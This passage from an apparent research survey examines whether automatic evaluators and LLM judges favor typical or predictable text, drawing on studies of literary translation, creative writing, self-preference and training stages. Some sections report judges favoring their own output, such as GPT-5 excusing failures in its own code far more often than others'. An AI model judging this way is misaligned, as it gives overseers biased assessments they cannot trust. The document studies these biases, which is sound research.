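The "stock" items set a common meaning against a correct one, and other tests do the same with whole answers and images. *OffsetBias*, from 2024, has 24 items in which the wrong answer fits a familiar saying, like the one about ice. *OffsetBias* reports that GPT-4o chose correctly on 23, GPT-3.5 on 11, and the reward model Eurus-RM-7B on 8. A score of 8 is low, but random guessing would miss its expected score of 12 by at least that much about 15% of the time. GPT-4o's near-perfect score suggests that these errors were mostly misunderstandings, which more capable evaluators avoid.

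Programs that judge images have a more persistent problem. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) built 45,400 pairs of images for simple prompts. One prompt is for an animal by a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The wrong one gets the branch wrong but shows a cat, a more typical animal. Other pairs compare a bean bag with a chair, or people who contradict a social stereotype with people who fit it. An evaluator passes if it gives the correct image a strictly higher score.

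| Evaluator | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 as a judge | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |

CLIPScore measures how well an image's numerical representation matches that of the text. Its pass rate of 25% means that the wrong image scored higher about three times out of four, whereas random scores would pass half the time. Image quality probably doesn't explain the result, because two automatic measures of quality gave the correct and wrong images nearly identical averages. If CLIPScore were only bad at counting branches, its pass rate should be close to that of random scores. The most likely reason the wrong images score higher is that they are more typical. Pairs in which both images show a cat, or both show a cockroach, would reveal how often the wrong image scores higher when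 typicality is equal.

GPT-5's result is weaker evidence of bias. GPT-5 rated each image separately on a four-point scale, so many pairs may have received equal ratings, which the test counts as failures. If it had given equal ratings to 40% of pairs and chosen correctly on 90% of the rest, it would have scored 54%. People saw both images side by side, which makes a misplaced branch easier to notice.

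Roy and colleagues also trained an evaluator on such pairs, and it passed 91% to 98% of the time, more often than people did. But the less typical image is correct in every pair, so an evaluator could pass every time just by choosing it. The new evaluator must have learned more than that, because it also beat the other metrics on Winoground, a separate test of matching images to captions. Still, a test for typicality bias also needs pairs in which the typical image is correct, or it will reward a bias toward atypical images.

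## Evaluators compared with experts on literary translation and creative writing

Literary translators and fiction writers often choose wording that few others would. Researchers can use an evaluator to score their work and machine output, then check whether the scores agree with experts' judgments. But human and machine texts also differ in accuracy, age and closeness to the source, so a low score for the human text can have several causes.

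### Machine translations that outscored human ones

In an early comparison, *The Limits of N-Gram Translation Evaluation Metrics* (Culy and Riehemann, 2003) used BLEU to score human and machine translations of two classics into German. The human translations were five versions of the first four chapters of Luke's Gospel and six of the first two chapters of *Tom Sawyer*. The machine translations came from two commercial programs, and other human versions served as references. With four references, the lowest-scoring human translation of Luke got 0.184 and the higher-scoring program got 0.197. For *Tom Sawyer*, the lowest human score was 0.192, while the programs got 0.222 and 0.189. Yet much of the programs' output was incomprehensible. One program translated "your saying so don't make it so" into German that means roughly "your proverb therefore does not make it with it".

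Five of the six human translators, though, made changes that German didn't require. In the list of Tom's treasures, one version changes a key to a knife and a one-eyed kitten to a rabbit, and another changes tadpoles to a piece of string. Culy and Riehemann assumed that all the human translations were good and didn't have anyone rate them, so a strict reader could say that translations with such changes deserved lower BLEU scores.

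Their better evidence is that a translation's rank depended on the style of the references. Krüger's translation of *Tom Sawyer* scored higher than Jacobi's against one pair of references (0.33 to 0.19) but lower against another (0.22 to 0.27). Most of the Bible translations kept close to the original, so the freest one scored poorly whichever references were used. A German translation of Mark's Gospel, scored as if it were a translation of Luke's, did about as well as the machine translations of Luke.

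*Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (Thai, Karpinska and colleagues, 2022) compared human and machine translations of about 121,000 paragraphs from 118 novels in 19 languages. Each paragraph had at least two human translations into English and one by Google Translate. Three literary translators compared human and machine versions of 150 paragraphs, not knowing that a machine had produced one of them, and preferred the human version 84% of the time. Across all paragraphs, BLEU scored Google's version higher 62% of the time, and BLONDE, a metric meant to reward consistency across sentences, did so 63% of the time. The learned metric BLEURT scored the human version higher, but only 54% of the time.

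The researchers scored each human translation against the other human translations of the same paragraph, and scored Google's version against the same ones. This can favor the machine even if every translation is equally good. Suppose that at each point where the wording could vary, 60% of translators choose the usual phrase and the rest each choose a phrase no one else uses. A program that always picks the usual phrase matches a human reference at 60% of these points, while a second human translator matches it at only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). The program still leads with four references, matching at least one of them at 97% of these points, compared with 58% for the human.

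Two details of the data probably made BLEU look better than it is. Some translators may have consulted earlier translations, which would raise the human translations' scores. The researchers also dropped paragraphs with a BLEU score below 5 to remove mismatched passages, and this may have removed some of the freest translations too. On the other hand, French, Russian and German supply 79% of the paragraphs, so they dominate the totals. In 12 of the 19 languages, BLEU's average score was higher for the human translations.

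BLEU also made false acceptances here, because it penalized the errors in Google's paragraphs too little, regardless of how it scored the human versions. Of the errors that the literary translators found in those paragraphs, 48% came from following the source too literally, and 16% were bad enough to ruin the passage, such as calling a male narrator "her".

### The same students, two verdicts

*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) tested newer evaluators on 188 literary paragraphs in English, German and Chinese. It measured how often a human translation scored higher than all of the strongest machine translations, which came from GPT-4o, DeepL, Google Translate and Qwen. A tie counted as a failure.

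| Who or what rated the translations | Human version on top |
|---|---|
| Professional translators, on a scale from 0 to 6 | 94% |
| Students, picking the best and worst version | 82% |
| Students, marking errors (MQM) | 43% |
| Students, on a scale from 0 to 6 | 43% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 21% |
| XCOMET-XL | 16% |
| GEMBA-MQM, adapted to literature | 10% |
| GEMBA-MQM, original | 5% |

XCOMET is a newer relative of COMET and comes in two sizes. GEMBA-MQM prompts a language model, here GPT-4o mini, to list a translation's errors. With one human and four machine versions, random scores would rank the human version first 20% of the time. XCOMET ranks it first about that often, and GEMBA-MQM does so much less often. Ties may explain part of GEMBA-MQM's result, since two translations with no marked errors get the same score. They can't explain all of it, because GEMBA-MQM also gave higher average scores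 to GPT-4o, and even to Google Translate, than to the human translators.

The students chose the human version as the best 82% of the time when they picked the best and worst translations. When they marked errors instead, nearly 60% of the human translations came out no better than the best machine version. Marking errors evidently made them miss a difference they could see, so a comparison with their error marks alone may understate how harsh the metrics are. They found no errors in 17% of GPT-4o's outputs, including some whose wording or style fell short of the human version. Professional translators also told the researchers that they sometimes leave something out or shift a meaning on purpose, and these choices would be counted as mistakes. An evaluator that imitates error marking can therefore follow its instructions well and still underrate a good literary translation.

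The researchers assumed that an experienced translator translates better than a machine. The professionals' ratings support this, but only four professionals took part. They worked six or ten hours each and covered three of the four language pairs.

The human translations were also the least typical. They shared the fewest words with the other versions and followed the source's sentence structure least closely. That fits a bias against unusual translations, but there are other possible explanations. GPT-4o mini may give GPT-4o's style higher scores because the two models are related. XCOMET's scores also fell as translations got longer, with a correlation of about −0.4, so a translator who needed more words for a passage would tend to lose points for length alone.

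### Asking a translator's questions

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LITRANSPROQA*, tried to build an evaluator that recognizes good literary translation. They first trained XCOMET-XL further, mostly on pairs of human and machine translations, to place the human one closer to the source. This barely helped. On average, the retrained versions ranked the human translation above the top machine versions 18% of the time, compared with 17% before.

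Their other approach, LiTransProQA, needs no training. They collected 45 questions that translators ask about their own drafts, for example whether the translation conveys the author's tone. Seven professional literary translators rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped questions that averaged below 4 and those that a language model nearly always answered the same way, which left 25. The language model answers each with yes (1 point), maybe (0.5) or no (0), and the final score is an average weighted toward the questions the translators thought important.

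On a test portion of the same 188 paragraphs, LiTransProQA ranked the human translation first 41% of the time, compared with 27% for the best existing metric and 45% for the students' error marking. On a second set, of contemporary fiction, the figures were 42% for LiTransProQA and 26% for the best existing metric.

LiTransProQA's better results do not seem to come from rewarding creative choices. When the researchers removed the four questions about literary devices, the unweighted version did about equally well on the second set (40% instead of 39%). Removing the five questions about general equivalence to the original lowered its result by six points. Giving the model detailed step-by-step instructions for each question also made the results worse.

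### When the freer translation is the more ordinary English

LiTransProQA did badly in a later test on new books. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) used 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels whose English translations came out in 2025 or 2026, too late for most language models to have been trained on them. A team of AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 translated roughly the first 30 pages of each novel. Fifteen avid readers then compared the human and machine versions passage by passage and preferred the human one in 522 of 772 judgments, or 68%.

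LiTransProQA gave the machine versions an average of 0.996 out of 1 and the human versions 0.920. This comparison was unfair to the human versions because the agents had used a modified LiTransProQA to review and revise their drafts. But CometKiwi and MetricX, which were not used in the drafting, also rated the machine versions better. CometKiwi averaged 0.760 for the machine versions and 0.722 for the human ones.

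The readers mostly praised the human translations for being smooth, clear and natural, which complicates the idea that evaluators punish novelty. In one Polish novel, the machine translation reads "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing", while the human translation has "your legs won't do what they're told to". The human version is probably further from the Polish wording, but it is much more ordinary English, so an evaluator that simply favored predictable English should have scored it higher. If CometKiwi and MetricX are biased here, the bias may be against translations that depart from the source. That is different from a bias against novelty and could even favor strange English.

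The readers' preference also varied. They preferred the machine version of one novel, *Hooked*, in 88% of judgments. When they read the whole excerpts without interruption, they chose the human version in only 19 of 30 cases, which could be chance. They could not reliably tell which version was which, and in 28 of 30 cases they believed that the one they preferred was human. They also had no access to the original, and an evaluator that reads the source can be right to mark down a translation that readers like. In an earlier example from Thai and colleagues, three readers who saw only English all preferred a human translation because it flowed better, but a professional who had the Russian text rejected it for small omissions and mistakes, such as "trained European chef" for a chef educated in Europe.

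### Praised phrases marked as errors

The most direct evidence about creative choices comes from translators who marked individual phrases. Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026), in *Creativity Bias*, used six passages of 97 to 182 words from poems, short stories and thrillers, in three language pairs: English to Dutch, English to Catalan and Russian to Dutch. Each passage had a translation by a professional, one by GPT-4o, and one that a professional had made by correcting GPT-4o's. Professional literary translators marked errors in all of them and also marked phrases that deserved praise. GPT-5.2 then marked errors as a judge. Adding up the counts for all passages gives these totals:

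| Version | Errors marked by professionals | Errors marked by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 49 | 104 |
| Machine, corrected by a professional | 80 | 110 |
| Machine, uncorrected | 157 | 109 |

Gerrits and colleagues conclude that the judge favors machine translations and penalizes creative solutions. It marked 15 of the 38 praised phrases as errors, seven of them major. The 15 include a Dutch verb meaning "splashes" where the English has "pours".

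But the totals also fit a simpler explanation: GPT-5.2 marks about the same number of errors whatever it reads. It marked 39% of the phrases that the professionals had praised and only about 32% of those they considered wrong, so it was roughly as likely to mark a brilliant phrase as an error as a bad one. This is similar to the shrinkage that makes a weak evaluator score everything near the average, and it hurts good translations most because their scores should be furthest above that average. To demonstrate a specific penalty on creativity, the researchers would have to show that GPT-5.2 marks praised phrases as errors more often than ordinary correct ones.

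Some of GPT-5.2's objections were wrong. An American second floor is a first floor in the Netherlands, but GPT-5.2 marked the correct Dutch conversion as an error in the human translation. It did not mark the same phrase in the corrected machine version, which again suggests inconsistency more than a fixed preference.

The judge also failed to recognize creativity when asked to look for it. Trained annotators had picked out phrases that can't be translated routinely, such as metaphors and idioms, and recorded whether each translation departed from the original, reproduced it or left it out. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on 64% of 564 cases, compared with the 62% it would have reached by answering "reproduced" every time. The judge found almost the same number of creative departures in the human, corrected and uncorrected versions (55, 56 and 54), although the annotators found most in the human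 translations. Another study, *Beyond Reproduction* (2026), also found human translators ahead on such phrases. They scored 0.246 for creativity, compared with 0.167 for the best of 23 language models.

The study also tested nine metrics, whose correlations with the number of creative departures ranged from −0.31 to 0.20. Agreement was much better for thrillers than for poems. Each overall correlation rests on fewer than 30 translations, so chance alone could produce correlations of about ±0.4. The results give no sign that these metrics favor creativity and are too imprecise to establish that they penalize it. The human error annotations may also be biased, because the professionals who marked the errors had produced the human translations themselves.

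### Stories by people and by models

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum with 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human raters and an open-source LLM judge scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without being told who or what had written them. The human raters' scores for the two groups differed significantly on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, both in favor of the AI stories. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11.

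A count of significant differences can mislead, because the judge's scores varied much less than the raters' on some qualities, which makes even a small gap significant. The size of the gap is more informative. The table shows how far the average AI story scored above the average human one:

| Quality | Human raters | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.15 | +0.70 |
| Fluency | +0.19 | +0.57 |
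| Originality | +0.05 | +0.32 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| Creativity | +0.11 | +0.10 |

The judge favored the AI stories on creativity no more than people did. It gave every AI story a 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90, so there was little room for a larger gap. On novelty, where it used more of the scale, it preferred the AI stories far more strongly than the raters did. Among the human stories alone, its scores also agreed poorly with the raters', with a rank correlation of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

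Tutone and colleagues suggest that the judge favors text that resembles its own language patterns. The human stories may well have resembled those patterns less. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, found that a professional author's next sentence is typically two to four times as unpredictable to language models as their own. But amateur stories from Reddit may also contain mistakes that AI stories lack, which would justify some of the gap in fluency. The two groups of stories also answered different prompts.

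*The human-authorship halo* (2025) helps to separate a preference for AI style from a preference for AI authorship. AI judges compared a science fiction passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau with an AI rewrite. With no labels, they chose the rewrite in 30 of 38 cases (79%). This fell to 18 of 39 (46%) when the researchers correctly labeled the rewrite as AI-generated, and rose to 33 of 39 (85%) when they labeled it as human. So the judges preferred something in the writing itself, and were less likely to choose it when told that an AI wrote it. One judge, Command R, wrote that Queneau's version "feels more like a parody or pastiche of sci-fi tropes". Parody can be deliberate, but the judge treated it as a failure to write proper science fiction. A false rejection of unusual work would look like this, although this is only one comment on one passage.

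Judges of creative writing can also fail without consistently preferring AI text. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) tested four judges on 60 examples and found accuracies between 52% and 57%, close to chance. The small sample gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so the true accuracies could be noticeably higher. The judges also tended to favour one verdict over others, which lowers accuracy regardless of the text's style.

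### Experts who preferred the machine

These comparisons are harder to interpret if experts themselves sometimes prefer machine writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading American writing programs, compete with three language models at writing passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The same 28 writers and 131 lay readers then compared the passages without knowing which ones humans had written.

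When the models worked only from a prompt, the expert writers preferred the human passages in 83% of cases. When the researchers had also trained the models on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages in 62%. An evaluator that scores AI writing above skilled human writing can therefore be right, and a developer can't measure its bias by counting how often it prefers the human text. The results don't show how well models write unusual prose of their own, because the task was to imitate an author, and a sentence that no other writer would produce may be typical of that author.

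Lay readers preferred the AI passages even without the extra training. They tended to say they chose a passage because it flowed or was easy to follow, while the experts talked about narrative voice, imagery and syntax. An evaluator trained on ratings from people like these lay readers can favor AI prose because it has learned their taste correctly.

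## Do evaluators favor text they find predictable?

Researchers can measure how predictable texts are, then check whether evaluators prefer the more predictable ones when quality is equal. This tests the effect of predictability more directly than comparing human and machine stories, which can't isolate it. The results conflict. Several studies find that judges and human raters favor predictable text, but a 2026 experiment found almost no evidence that training strengthens this preference in judges.

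### How researchers measure it

A language model reads both texts and gives each a surprise score. If the scores differ by 1, the average token in one text is about 2.7 times as probable as in the other. The researchers then fit a formula that predicts the evaluator's choices from this difference and from any other traits they want to hold constant:

log-odds of choosing A = α × (surprise of B − surprise of A) + b × (other differences)

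The log-odds are ln[p / (1 − p)], where *p* is the probability of choosing A. In the Bradley-Terry model, they equal the difference in score.

The estimate also absorbs anything the researchers left out. If predictable texts tend to be clearer and the formula has no term for clarity, α includes part of clarity's effect. Roughly,

measured α = true α + unmeasured quality that comes with one unit less surprise

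An unbiased evaluator would therefore appear to have an α of 0.5 if texts were better by 0.5 per unit of predictability in ways nobody had measured. Studies disagree mostly about this second term, the unmeasured difference in quality.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

Research on this question began with self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) measured it in eight language models, using a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. As a judge, it agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

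A gap like this can arise without any bias, because people chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose GPT-4's answer was actually better in 95% of them, and people picked the worse answer 8% of the time. They would choose GPT-4's answer in 88% of pairs, but most of their votes against it would be mistakes. A perfect judge would then agree with 99.5% of the votes for GPT-4 and 38% of the votes against it, which is a larger gap than GPT-4's.

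Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favor their own answers because they find them predictable. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people chose each answer. Four of the six models in this test favored answers with low perplexity more strongly than people did, and so did several Llama models in a follow-up. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers, so predictability seemed to matter more than authorship. The test left out GPT-4 because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities.

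Human votes are an imperfect standard here too, because voters' mistakes weaken the link between their choices and predictability. If the more predictable answer is better in 70% of pairs, a perfect judge picks it 70% of the time, while people who err in a fifth of cases pick it only 62% of the time, so the judge would wrongly appear biased toward predictable text. This objection is weaker for small 2023 models such as Vicuna-7B, which probably made more mistakes than the voters did.

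Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in news summaries rated by both GPT-4 and human experts. They used an older OpenAI model to calculate perplexity. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, while those it rated 5 averaged 5.34. Summaries that the experts rated 2 and 5 had much closer averages, 6.80 and 6.36.

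GPT-4 also tended to give higher coherence ratings to summaries of more predictable articles. The articles had an average perplexity of 8.32 when it rated the summary 2 and 6.51 when it rated the summary 5. For the experts' ratings, the averages were 7.67 and 7.63. This makes it harder to explain GPT-4's higher ratings by the quality of the summaries. If predictable articles were easier to summarize well, the experts should have rated those summaries higher too.

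### How strongly human raters favor typical answers

Human raters may have the same preference, as Zhang and colleagues argue. They analyzed 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings of chatbot answers. They estimated α at 0.57 with one large base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

The two answers in a pair usually differed by about 0.6 in surprise (one standard deviation). At that difference, the fitted formula gives the more typical (less surprising) answer about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating, compared with 41% for the other answer. The gap is 17 to 19 percentage points, depending on the base model.

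Answers matched on correctness can still differ in coherence and clarity, and the analysis didn't control for length. For an α of 0.57 to arise without any bias, the more predictable of two answers one unit apart would have to deserve the higher rating 64% of the time, which isn't implausible.

A second analysis gives some reason to suspect such a link. Zhang and colleagues repeated the estimate on all 28,283 pairs, adding the difference in correctness to the formula, and α fell slightly to between 0.46 and 0.49. But their figures imply that the differences in predictability were about twice as large in the full set. Answers that differ in correctness therefore seem to differ more in predictability, and the same could be true of clarity.

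They also counted how often the preferred answer in four other preference datasets was the one to which a base model assigned the higher probability. Across five base models, the rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no relation. With 2,500 pairs per dataset, the margin of error is about two points, so the lowest rate could be chance. These datasets mostly lack separate ratings for correctness, so the preferred answers may simply have been better. GPT-4 supplied the labels for one dataset, UltraFeedback, so its rates of 57.5% to 60.2% reflect an LLM judge's preferences rather than people's.

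### The same answers, read by different judges

Researchers can hold quality fixed by having different judges rate the same text. *Who Judges Matters* did this with four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Each family answered 194 prompts, and judges from all four families compared every pair of answers in both orders. No judge rated its own output, though some rated answers by a different-sized model from the same family.

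When different judges compared the same answers, answers won more often with a judge from their own model family, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Qwen's answers won 62% of comparisons with Qwen's judge and 54% with the other judges, while Yi's won 50% with Yi's judge and 42% with the others. Looking only at how each judge rated its own family's answers against the others mostly measures the quality of the answers. Qwen's judge favored Qwen's answers by 16 points and Yi's judge showed no such preference for Yi's, but Qwen's answers were the best overall and Yi's were the worst.

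Answers from a judge's own family were also much more predictable to the judge. Their average token had a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for answers from other families. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the effect of sharing a family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds. Predictability may therefore explain much of the favoritism, but probably not all of it.

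The 61% does not measure how much of the favoritism predictability causes. A Qwen judge and a Qwen writer may have learned the same facts, mistakes and ideas about what a good answer includes, which would make the writer's answers both more predictable and more convincing to the judge. Adding a variable to this kind of model can also shrink the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. The researchers measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer and controlled for quality partly with the judges' own verdicts. The family effect remained when they checked some of the pairs against human verdicts, but the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labeled.

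When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the judges chose a different winner in 55% of cases. The study counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any real preference. Among the verdicts that stayed the same after the swap, the same-family advantage was 21 points, although those verdicts came disproportionately from certain judges.

### Self-preference that predictability does not explain

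When criteria are objective, we can identify a judge's errors without relying on anyone's taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether computer code would pass specific tests, then ran the tests. When code failed a test, GPT-5 had wrongly predicted a pass 38% of the time for its own code and 2% of the time, on average, for code by unrelated models.

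Test difficulty explains part of that twentyfold difference, because a model that programs well mostly fails hard tests, where mistakes are difficult to spot. A comparison of GPT-5 with each of three other strong models controls for this by using only tests that both models failed. GPT-5 still overlooked its own failures 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's.

For nine open-weight judges, the researchers could also measure perplexity. Among the quarter of programs that each judge found most predictable, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to excuse their own failures as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, where it showed no self-preference. Predictability therefore doesn't fully explain self-preference for code, although a judge's own programs could still be more predictable to it than the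 others in that quarter.

Whether a judge recognized its own code made a larger difference. The ratio was 1.88 for programs it correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. Judges may favor code because they recognize it, but they may also be more likely to identify code as their own because they already judge it correct.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by giving ten language models the same list of 200 one-sentence ideas for a story's events, characters, setting and style. Each model repeatedly chose the 20 ideas it considered most useful for one story, and all ten models then rated the selections on a scale from 1 to 7. The models' tastes were distinct enough that a simple program, using only the choices, could correctly identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time,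 compared with 10% by guessing.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 did so by more than a point, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two neighboring scores, self-preference averaged 0.003 points. On originality, judges rated their own selections slightly lower. So judges showed no general preference for the kinds of ideas they would have chosen themselves. This suggests that a preference for the familiar may concern wording more than ideas, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't measure how probable each judge found a selection.

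Judges rated a selection about 0.4 points higher when it was labeled "your own selection" than when it was labeled as another language model's, regardless of which label was true. If judges attribute a text to themselves because of its style, they could score it higher even if predictability itself has no effect.

### Languages and writing styles

Comparing languages provides another test, because English is usually more predictable to models than Swahili or Yoruba. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions, with one answer in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges tended to favor the English answer, despite instructions to ignore language.

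For the judge that the researchers analyzed in most detail, preference correlated only −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding the language of the answers to perplexity improved predictions of the judge's preference, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. They conclude that perplexity can't fully explain the bias.

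That conclusion depends on how well they measured perplexity. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style so that unfamiliar phrasing would not distort the result, but they couldn't check all the rewrites by hand. They acknowledge that any error in the measurement would make the effect of language look larger. Some judges were also close to guessing in Swahili and Yoruba, so they may have rejected answers because of their poor ability in those languages rather than because the text was unpredictable.

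Even within one language, models have recognizable writing styles. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models favor some of these styles in *One Bias After Another*. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 chatbot answers was under each of ten language models. From each model's figure, they then subtracted the median for the other nine. The difference measures how much an answer resembles that model's writing in particular.

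This measure's correlation with the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. For some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, and it was positive for some and negative for others. Reward models therefore respond to particular styles, though usually weakly. The subtraction removes most of what makes a text predictable to every model, so the test is weak evidence on whether reward models prefer predictable text in general. The researchers also did not control for quality, so a reward model might favor one model's style because that model writes better answers.

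Fein and colleagues also developed a way to remove some biases from a finished reward model. To correct for length, they collect the network's internal representations of long and short correct answers, which are lists of numbers, and average each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, *p*, scaled to length 1. They then remove the part of any new representation, *h*, that lies along this direction:

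corrected h = h − (p · h) p

In two dimensions, for example, removing the length direction (1, 0) from the representation (3, 4) would leave (0, 4). The reward model then scores the corrected representation. In an older reward model that favored long answers, this correction reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five reward models dropped only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

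The method also reduced biases against expressions of uncertainty and toward answers in certain positions. But the researchers say it can't easily fix sensitivity to style, because the network's signals for style are entangled with those for quality. A general preference for predictable text could pose the same problem. To find the direction for that preference, developers would need many predictable and unpredictable texts of equal quality, which are hard to produce.

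### Two model families followed through training

The most direct evidence against the claim that evaluators favor predictable text comes from an experiment on training. Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot by training it further, which tends to make its writing more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether this training also makes the model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If so, a model that learned to write more originally would get no credit for it from a judge with the same training.

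The study used OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models, because their developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a base model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

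Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. To test whether training had made the writing more predictable, the researchers measured how surprising each family's stories were to the other family's base model. By this measure, stories by Zephyr's trained models were 24% to 25% less surprising per token than those by Zephyr's base model. For OLMo-2, the drop was 7% to 9%.

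All seven models then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave each model a text that ended just before the letter of the better response and recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token.

A model that can't judge stories still produces such probabilities, so the researchers first ran a competence check. Each judge saw 60 stories, each paired with the same words in random order, and had to prefer the intact story at least 80% of the time. The table shows the results of this check and then the main result, which is how many percentage points a story's chance of being chosen rises when its surprise is one unit lower. A negative number means the judge leaned toward the less predictable story.

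| Judge | Chose intact story as "better" | Chose intact story as "more creative" | Lean toward predictable, "better" | Lean toward predictable, "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% | 5.7 | 9.6 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 97% | 47% | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% | −2.4 | −4.0 |
| Zephyr SFT | 88% | 13% | −2.3 | −5.2 |
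| Zephyr DPO | 98% | 40% | −7.6 | −12.0 |

Every judge passed the check when asked which story was better, so the results for that question are more reliable. OLMo-2's judges favored predictable stories, but the base model already did. For an average pair of stories, which differed by about 0.4 in surprise, this preference was 2.3 points for the base model and 2.8 for the final one. Zephyr's judges favored the less predictable stories, if they had a preference at all. Training did not raise any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story by as much as one point.

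With only ten prompts, the true growth could be larger. The researchers estimated with 95% confidence that it was at most 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for pairs with the widest differences in surprise. They warn that such estimates can be too optimistic with so few prompts.

When asked which story was "more creative", both base models passed the competence check and every trained model failed. Most trained models tended to choose whichever response came first, so they did about as well as guessing. Zephyr's SFT model instead preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. This is the opposite of a bias against novelty, and it would lead to false acceptances.

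They confirmed that the word itself caused the failure. The two SFT models still failed when the question about creativity appeared in their normal chat format, and passed in either format when asked which story was better. The second question was originally ungrammatical ("The more better response"), but a corrected version gave similar results. Passing the check doesn't make a model a good judge. Even when asked which story was better, the judges chose the story written for the given prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

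Training changed other biases more clearly. When asked which story was more creative, OLMo-2's base model gave almost no weight to length, while its final model favored longer stories. The order of the stories also affected the final model's choices more than twice as much as the base model's.

Each pair mixed training stages, so the less predictable story usually came from a less trained model. When the researchers controlled for the stage, OLMo-2's trained judges no longer favored predictable stories, and some estimates showed a slight preference for less predictable ones. The researchers therefore don't claim to know which kind of story the judges prefer, only that they found no growth in the preference for predictable ones.

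In their failed follow-up, asking Zephyr for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable, perhaps because the model produced melodrama instead. Raising the temperature made them less predictable, but one of the resulting stories describes a river on a map that "hasn't existed for centuries". The researchers rated eight pairs blind and preferred the more predictable story in six, so a judge with the same preference might be judging quality correctly.

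### What could reconcile the results

Some of these findings are compatible because Wataoka and colleagues tested whether finished models favor predictable text, while Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training makes them favor it more. A judge could get the preference from its base model and keep it unchanged, which fits OLMo-2 but not Zephyr.

Putting the estimates on the same scale also narrows the gap. When two answers are almost evenly matched, Zhang and colleagues' α for human raters implies that one unit less surprise raises an answer's chance of winning by 14 to 16 points. For OLMo-2's judges the increase was 5 to 7 points, but the margin of error for the final judge extends to 18. The experiment therefore can't rule out that this judge favors predictable text as strongly as the human raters seemed to. It can rule this out for Zephyr's trained judges, whose margins of error extend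 to at most 3 points.

Even if a judge's preference for familiar text stays constant, its effects could grow, because training changes which text is familiar to the model. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that stories from later training stages were more familiar to the fully trained model of the same family. A trained judge might therefore favor its own family's writing more than it did before training. Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges read only the other family's stories, so the study did not test this.

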